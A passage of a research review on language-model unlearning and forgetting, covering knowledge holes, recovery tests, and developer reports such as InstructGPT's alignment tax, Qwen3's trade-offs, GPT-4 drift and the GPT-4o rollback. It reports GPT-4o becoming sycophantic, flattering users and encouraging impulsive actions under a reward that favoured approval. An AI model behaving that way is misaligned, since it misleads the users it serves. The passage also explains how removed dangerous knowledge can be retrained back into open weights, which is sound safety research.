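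The latent results can't show how often users would meet such failures, because the researchers selected these questions for their bad answers. RMU's 98.7% is 74 of the 75 questions selected this way. The adjacent questions are better evidence, since the researchers generated them without looking at any unlearned model's answers. RMU gave very poor answers to 48 of 105 (46%, with a standard error of about 5 points). Even these questions aren't a sample of ordinary use, because they all start from keywords in the forget set.

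The latent questions for the three methods tested on Mistral included some about cooking, history and mythology, which suggests that the damage spread widely. Those for RMU were nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related research, so its damage may have been more local.

The damage to adjacent knowledge can depend heavily on how far a developer pushes the removal. Ko and colleagues ran LLMU, GAKL and NPO until the model gave no harmful answers on the forget set. After 600 steps of LLMU, 4% of the model's answers on that set were still harmful, but only 0.6% of its answers to adjacent questions were very poor (a score of 1). By step 740, the harmful answers had disappeared, and the share of very poor answers had risen to 38.5%. Nearly all the measured damage therefore came as the share of harmful answers fell from 4% to zero. However, the search could still find questions that the model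 failed at step 600.

To check the judge, Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times with full fine-tuning and had three OpenAI models score the answers. The share of answers rated very poor was near 23% for adjacent questions and 59% for latent ones, and differed by only about 3 percentage points between judges. They may agree partly because models from one company can share biases. The average adjacent score varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the ten-point scale, so a single run is a poor basis for ranking the methods.

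### Why repairs open new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the model they had changed with LLMU by training it on the questions it failed. Ordinary training eliminated the very poor answers to adjacent questions, but harmful answers on the forget set returned in 10% of cases. A new search also found latent questions on which 65.5% of the answers scored 1. Training with a KL penalty reduced that share to 15.0%, but harmful answers returned in 90% of cases.

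They then tried adding failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the original model. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the protection was weak even for the questions they added. Among the 600 latent questions in the new retain set, the share with a score below 2 fell only from 89.7% to 62.0%. Over three rounds, the share of very poor answers to adjacent questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then to 65.2%, then to 27.6%. Each new search found latent questions that the model mostly failed.

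Repairing a known hole doesn't end the problem, because each repair changes shared weights again and the search then adapts to the new model. Part of the difficulty may come from the experiment's design, because the researchers kept the retain set at 817 questions. The added questions therefore replaced 700 of the original ones, which were then no longer protected. Each search keeps only failures, so its failure rate doesn't reliably show whether holes have become rarer.

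### Predicting the damage

Finding holes this way requires running the unlearning first. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage before updating the model. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages, and removed each set separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own outputs.

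They measured the effect at three levels: the intended loss on the forget set, damage to other passages on the same topic, and damage to unrelated topics. At each level, they used the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If perplexity doubles, the model gives the actual next token about half as much probability as before.

Gradient ascent on Llama multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on unrelated topics. Average damage fell in the same order for both models and all three methods. NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller side effects, but they multiplied perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65, so this comparison doesn't show that they are more selective than gradient ascent.

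Su and colleagues also tested Llama with multiple-choice questions about the passages after gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set fell by only 9.3 points, from 61.4% to 52.1%, although perplexity had risen fivefold. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics, a difference of less than a point, whereas perplexity clearly separated same-topic damage from damage to unrelated topics.

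To compare forget sets that lost different amounts, the researchers predicted a ratio:

damage ratio = ln(perplexity rise on the tested set) / ln(perplexity rise on the forget set)

For the Llama averages above, the ratio is 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for unrelated topics. The researchers trained three kinds of statistical model to predict the ratio from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, variety and similarity in meaning. The strongest predictor was the distance between the two sets' average positions in a space that places texts with similar meanings close together, with less damage when the sets were further apart.

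After training on nine topics, the best statistical model for each case explained 58% to 89% of the variation on the tenth. That range is somewhat inflated because the best model was chosen after seeing the test results. Choosing each model by cross-validation on the first nine topics would have given a range of 50% to 87%. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the model chosen this way explained 87% of the variation in cross-validation but only 50% on the tenth topic.

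Su and colleagues report inconsistent rank correlations, which measure how well the predictions rank cases by risk. For gradient ascent and UNDIAL, they give values of 0.86 to 0.93 in one place, but 0.54 and 0.59 for Llama in another. They describe the cross-validation as the same in both places and don't explain the difference.

The test may also be easier than the decisions developers face. The ten topics were well separated, so part of the accuracy may come from distinguishing passages on the same topic from passages on unrelated ones, which a developer could do without a statistical model. It is harder to predict which harmless facts about viruses will disappear along with the dangerous ones. RMU, a common method for removing dangerous knowledge, wasn't among the three methods tested.

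## Tests of whether a lost ability is gone or out of reach

A fine-tuned model that fails a question it used to answer may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge in its weights but no longer use it for that question. The test score is the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by changing the prompt, examining the model's activations, or measuring how much retraining it takes to restore the score.

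If training on medical questions accidentally blocks a model's access to its arithmetic without erasing it, the developer can restore the ability with little effort. Easy recovery is a problem when the developer meant to remove the knowledge, because other people may be able to restore it too.

### Changing the prompt

In 2024, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Mitchell Springer and Aditi Raghunathan reported that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost. They proposed that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on summaries might summarize a text when asked to translate it, even though it can still translate.

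In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether lost abilities were gone or out of reach in four models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They represented each task by a function vector, which they computed by giving a model examples of the task, averaging the output of each attention head, and summing the averages for the ten heads that most influenced the right answer. One of the tasks was HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts. After the models had learned a series of new tasks, adding the original HellaSwag vector raised the HellaSwag score by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. Subtracting the vector for a newly learned task raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1.

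The subtraction is the stronger evidence because it adds no information about the old task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that new tasks overshadow old ones without overwriting them, but they report the best of the results from five layers, which makes the gains look larger. In addition, a gain shows restored access only if the same adjustment helps the original model less.

A model may still have the knowledge even when a new prompt fails to help. After Llama-2-7B-chat was trained on one series of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples. The loss was more than three times as large with the examples, even though they should have made the task clearer.

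A prompt can also raise a score by supplying the answers, especially if it comes from an automated search. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. Such a prompt could therefore contain the answers, though the calculation doesn't show that it does. A short rewording of a question would hold far less. Prompts found by automated search restored nearly all of an unlearned model's accuracy when it picked a letter, but helped little when it had to write out the answer.

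### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the right answer from a model's activations while the model stays frozen. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the activations still contain the relevant information. The output heads that Kim, Lee and colleagues retrained worked in much the same way and recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost.

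A successful probe doesn't show that the model can use the information, because the model's later layers may not use the features the probe relies on. A probe, like a retrained head, may also succeed with only general features. For unlearning, researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a model that never saw the forget set.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for a similar comparison of activations. It found that a model's outputs can pass the usual unlearning tests while recoverable traces remain inside the model. It therefore recommends checking whether an unlearned model's activations resemble those of a retrained one, and whether the remaining differences are random or follow a pattern.

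### Retraining without giving away the answers

Retraining tests whether the model itself can use what it still stores. The usual measure compares the training needed to regain an ability with the training needed to learn it from scratch. If a model regains its score in 100 steps and a model without the knowledge needs 1,000 to reach the same score, the saving is 90%. Hetherington and Seidenberg's early relearning tests used the same idea.

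A stricter test uses retraining data that cannot supply the answers. For such a test, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

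The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for the copy taken after those 150 steps and 96% for the one taken at the end. Since the facts were invented, training on one half could teach the model very little about the other. Zheng and colleagues call such a drop spurious forgetting, because the model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to the old task.

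Half of the old questions is a lot of training data, so this experiment shows that the facts survived, but not how little retraining would restore access to them. A smaller test used a Llama model with 7 billion weights that had stopped refusing harmful requests after brief training. Ten examples of refusals raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. But refusing is a simple response, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never learned it.

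### Freezing the lower layers

The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in much the same directions as the original question training, which suggests that these steps mainly undid that training. Later steps moved the weights in very different directions, especially in the lower layers. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the lowest layers and the input embeddings, which turn tokens into activations.

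With seven layers frozen and training stopped early, the model answered 44% of the old questions correctly, compared with 11% after ordinary training. Both versions answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly, so the frozen model didn't forget less by learning less. Elastic weight consolidation and gradient projection each reached only about 13% on the old questions with similar learning, while replaying 20% of the old data reached 77%. Retraining had shown that about 96% of the old facts were still available, so freezing left many of them out of reach.

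In pretrained models, the best number of frozen layers depended on what the model had to learn. Freezing three layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its average score after eight varied tasks from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model learned a series of factual edits, freezing three layers throughout lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%. Freezing only one layer, and only after the first group of edits, raised it to 70.9%.

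### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can lose access to thousands of facts within a few steps. Questions about home towns resemble each other, so the model's internal keys for them share a component:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

Any two such keys overlap by about α, so an update for a new fact also affects the model's responses to old ones. If the new answers all belong to a limited group, the updates' shared effect is to move all the old responses towards that group.

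Suppose a model gives Boston a score of 5, Leeds 3 and Tokyo 2 as someone's home town, and Boston is right. If fine-tuning then teaches the model about new people who all come from Asian cities, it might add 4 to the score of every Asian city. The model now answers Tokyo, with a score of 6, but still scores Boston above Leeds. Subtracting the 4 restores the right answer. If training had instead changed this person's scores so that Leeds scored higher than Boston, the subtraction wouldn't restore it.

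Palit and colleagues created these conditions in small transformers trained on invented biographies. Recall collapsed for old facts whose answers lay outside the new group, partly recovered without any replay, and then slowly declined. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores eliminated the collapse but not the slow decline. The collapse was therefore a loss of access, while the slow decline came from changes to individual facts.

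They attribute the recovery to normalisation layers, which keep the overall size of the activations fixed. As the common shift grows, the part that distinguishes one fact from another must therefore shrink. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them, so further training reduces the shift.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion weights, when it learned random details about invented people. When it learned the manufacturers of real products, old facts never came back during training. The researchers suggest this is because the kind of product helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. Removing the strongest component of the update from every weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

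An ability can therefore stay out of reach until the end of training without being gone. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version did at the same level of new learning. This evidence comes from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too.

### When recovery fails

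A model that doesn't recover may still contain the knowledge. In the reset experiments described earlier, Peng and colleagues reset the query-key weights of a model that had memorised a small set of sequences, then retrained it on a tenth of them. The model recovered 42% of the rest. A model that had memorised a much larger set recovered only 3%. They suggest that access to a larger memory is harder to restore from a tenth of the data. Retraining for too long also erased the sequences left out of retraining, so they reported the highest recovery in each run.

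They also mixed 1% of the old sequences into training on a new search skill. This raised the surviving share of memorised information from 19% to 76% with value-output training and from 28% to 56% with feed-forward training. The larger gain with value-output training supports their view that it mostly disrupts access to stored information, while feed-forward training overwrites more of it.

If a model has no room left for new learning, some of what it loses in fine-tuning must be gone rather than out of reach. This was true of one of the small English models that Marek and colleagues trained on Spanish. They put the typical capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per weight.

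### When retraining teaches

Retraining can also raise a score without recovering lost knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had no knowledge of those authors before the fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to patterns that the questions share. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester could have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

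The best control is a model that never learned the material but gets the same retraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) includes models pretrained on filtered data in its relearning comparisons. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compares unlearned models with a model trained without the removed images. On a set of faces, every unlearned model regained more of the removed content than that model did, but on handwritten digits, every one regained less. The unlearned models may have learned to avoid the removed digit, which is different from never having learned it.

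The direction of weight changes can also help distinguish recovery from new learning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) removed a logical clause from a network, then trained the network on unrelated clauses. Nearly all of the resulting weight change was parallel to the change that had erased the clause. This suggests that the training was reversing the erasure, especially since the new data didn't contain the erased clause.

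### Reversible and irreversible loss after unlearning

Knowledge that developers tried to remove has often returned after limited further training, sometimes on unrelated material. *SoK* (2026) found that, for most of the unlearning methods it tested, the resulting models behaved very differently from a retrained model in recovery tests. The risk of recovery matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Training meant to repair a model can also bring back removed knowledge, as when harmful answers returned after Ko and colleagues trained a model to fill its knowledge holes.

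In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning by whether it also damages retained knowledge and whether the lost performance returns after brief retraining. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 successive removals of scientific abstracts and code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, and then retrained it on the removed texts. Before the removals, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

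| Learning rate during unlearning | After unlearning: forget / retain | After retraining: forget / retain | Shift in activations before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2 |

The recovery on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the retraining supplied the same texts again. The retain set gives stronger evidence, because the retraining included none of its texts. Its score still rose from 6.2% to 65.0% at the middle learning rate, and such brief training could hardly have taught the model that much from scratch.

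At the highest rate, neither score recovered. The scores just after unlearning were little help in predicting which models would recover, since all three had almost stopped working. The activations distinguished the models much better. Xu and colleagues measured how far activations had moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model, and the shift was more than ten times as large in the model that didn't recover. They found broadly similar behaviour in other models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

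Developers want unlearning to be irreversible without damaging anything else, and none of the main experiments achieved this. A method that updates only the weights it identifies as influential came closest. It lowered the forget-set score from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this loss only "seemingly irreversible" because they had deliberately restricted the retraining. The method also lowered the model's score on the retain set by 14 points.

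## Reports from developers of deployed models

Most of the experiments above used open models, and the best experiments changed one thing at a time. Developers' reports describe the systems people actually use, but they are weaker evidence about causes. A commercial update usually combines new data, rewards and settings, and developers seldom train a second model that leaves one of these out. Developers also choose what to publish, so a lack of reported losses doesn't show that there were none. The most useful reports compare the same model before and after a particular stage of training, as OpenAI did in 2022.

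### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training in three steps. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers written by contractors. The team then trained a reward model to predict which of several answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered customers' prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO increased the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly.

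PPO training lowered the model's scores on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would encourage people to use models that were more capable but less well behaved. Their remedy was a form of replay, which added pretraining text to the reinforcement learning. The model was trained to maximise:

average of [reward − β × ln(p/p₀)] over its own answers + γ × average of ln p over pretraining text

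Here p is the probability the model gives to a text, and p₀ is the probability under the supervised model that PPO started from. The first average is the reward with a KL penalty, and the second rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

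The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, which have 175 billion weights. Each cell lists the scores for GPT-3, the model trained with PPO alone, and the model trained with PPO and pretraining text, in that order.

| Test | With examples in the prompt | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 79.1 / 75.9 / 82.0 | 78.1 / 74.3 / 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 / 52.0 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 43.7 / 59.9 |
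| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 / 27.8 / 33.3 | 27.5 / 13.1 / 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 / 26.6 / 36.8 | 38.9 / 24.2 / 34.3 |

When the prompt included examples, the remedy eliminated the loss on two tests and recovered about three-quarters of it on the others. Without examples, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP.

Adding pretraining text hardly changed how often contractors preferred the model's answers, so the model didn't keep its old abilities just by learning less of what they wanted. But it did reduce the gains in truthfulness. On one version of the TruthfulQA test, the largest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25% of the time, which rose to 75% after PPO alone and 69% after PPO with pretraining text. For the smallest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so adding pretraining text removed most of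 the improvement.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining text. On the smallest model, they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value and used the original GPT-3 as the reference. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applied only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. This fits the later findings of Marek and colleagues, who almost eliminated forgetting by applying a KL penalty to text resembling the pretraining data.

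Even with replay, the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them when the team trained it for twice as long. It is unclear how much such losses mattered to customers, because question answering and classification made up only about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Trade-offs in later technical reports

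A developer may also measure a loss and decide to accept it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba post-trained its larger models in four stages. Each model first learned from worked examples of long reasoning, then practised mathematics, coding and similar problems with reinforcement learning. In the third stage, supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer with or without written reasoning. The fourth stage used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

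The team tested a model with 32 billion weights after each of the last three stages. These are some of its scores when it reasoned before answering:

| Test | After reasoning practice | After learning both modes | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Using tools (the team's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
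| Competition mathematics (AIME'24) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

A Qwen model's scores fell by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.7 in coding, but rose by 12 points in following instructions and 22 in using tools. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised abilities, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

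The mathematics test has only 30 questions, and the score fell by the equivalent of less than one question. But the team averaged 64 answers to each question, so chance variation in the answers adds a standard error of at most about 1.2 points to the difference in scores. The model probably got worse at these questions, though they are a small sample of mathematics.

The loss occurred even though the team had taken a precaution against it. For the third stage, the team had the model write new reasoning answers to earlier problems and kept the good ones as training data. The experiments described earlier suggest that training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than training on answers from another source. The team published no run without this precaution, so its benefit is unknown. The figures also do not clearly show that reinforcement learning causes less loss than supervised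 training, since mathematics scores fell more in the supervised stage and coding scores fell slightly more in the last stage.

The Qwen team also tried to keep early training from limiting what the model could learn in the reinforcement learning that followed, so it kept the first stage short and used few examples. *Qwen3 Technical Report* presents this as a design choice and doesn't compare it with a longer first stage.

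Meta reported a different technique in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At each stage of post-training, it averaged the weights of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings. This could reduce side effects that the models don't share. Meta's short description of the step doesn't include a reason for it or a measured benefit, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the averaging prevented.

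### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

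The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Separate tests could miss such a problem. Suppose frank answers earn 0.25 more reward on average than flattering ones, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. Frank answers would still earn more after any one change, but flattering answers would earn 0.05 more after all three. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or measured each change's contribution, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

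Unlike with most of the side effects described above, the model didn't need to lose any knowledge to become sycophantic, because part of the new reward favoured that behaviour. A test of mathematics or general knowledge would probably not have detected the change.

OpenAI's checks before the release had given mixed signals:

- Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
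- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The company released the update because users had responded well to it in a trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well in it.

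OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The return to the old model is good evidence that the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which part caused the damage. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

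### Drift between versions of GPT-4

Outside researchers can compare versions of a commercial model too, though they usually don't know what the developer changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are some of the results for GPT-4 from a later revision of the study:

| Test | March | June |
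|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed after removal of other text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Multi-step questions, using a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the tests had measured changes in behaviour and gave no evidence of lost capability.

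Formatting distorted the coding results. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped the testing website from running them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one, although the test had only 50 problems. Formatting also distorted the apparent improvement on multi-step questions. In at least one case, the March version found the right answer, but the program that searched for answers missed it because the model hadn't used the required format.

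The prime-number result is harder to interpret because the first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argue that neither version could tell primes from composites, and that the apparent decline came from a change in which answer the model guessed.

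Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. The March version scored 84%, whereas always answering "prime" would have scored 50%. This may still be compatible with the critics' result, because the critics had excluded numbers with small factors and the revised study hadn't. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the study's range are divisible by 2 or 5, so a model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but checking the last digit would be enough to get that score.

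The June version showed even less skill, calling nearly 99% of the numbers composite. It also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. In March, asking for step-by-step reasoning had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. The change therefore looks at least partly like a failure to follow the instruction. To check whether the ability had survived, the researchers would have needed another way to make the June version reason, as in the recovery tests of the previous section.

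The critics' case is strongest against the claim that capabilities were lost. But they also assumed that a model's capabilities stay largely the same after pretraining, and the experiments on forgetting show that this isn't always true. Even when an ability survives, that doesn't help a company much if its software depends on the old behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that changes in behaviour can break products built on a model.

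Average scores also understated the drift. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of these changes could be random. Chen and colleagues checked for randomness in GPT-3.5 by asking each version the opinion questions twice. The March version's answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time and the June version's 7.0%, whereas 27% of answers changed from March to June, so most of that change was real drift.

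*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but a provider can update the model behind a name without telling users. The paper's review of earlier work criticises studies of this kind because none reports the smallest change it could reliably detect.

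### Unlearning in deployed models

No developer appears to have publicly reported using knowledge unlearning in a deployed model. The closest known case is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026. According to ITPro, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities. This might have involved unlearning, but the company could also have left out certain training data or changed the rewards. Anthropic didn't specify in the statement which methods it tried or whether they worked.

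The results are consistent with a selective reduction in cybersecurity ability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged from Anthropic's documentation that the model was about as good at cybersecurity as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and more capable overall. According to The Decoder, its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But a model that had received little new training in cybersecurity might show the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the attempted reduction.

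The document test also provides little evidence about side effects. Any damage from the reduction would most likely appear in closely related abilities, such as finding bugs in ordinary software or defending a network.

Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk uses. Such filters don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause forgetting, though they may block legitimate requests. They protect a model only while the developer controls access to it, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Unlearning would therefore be most useful for openly released models, although outsiders can retrain those to recover the removed knowledge.
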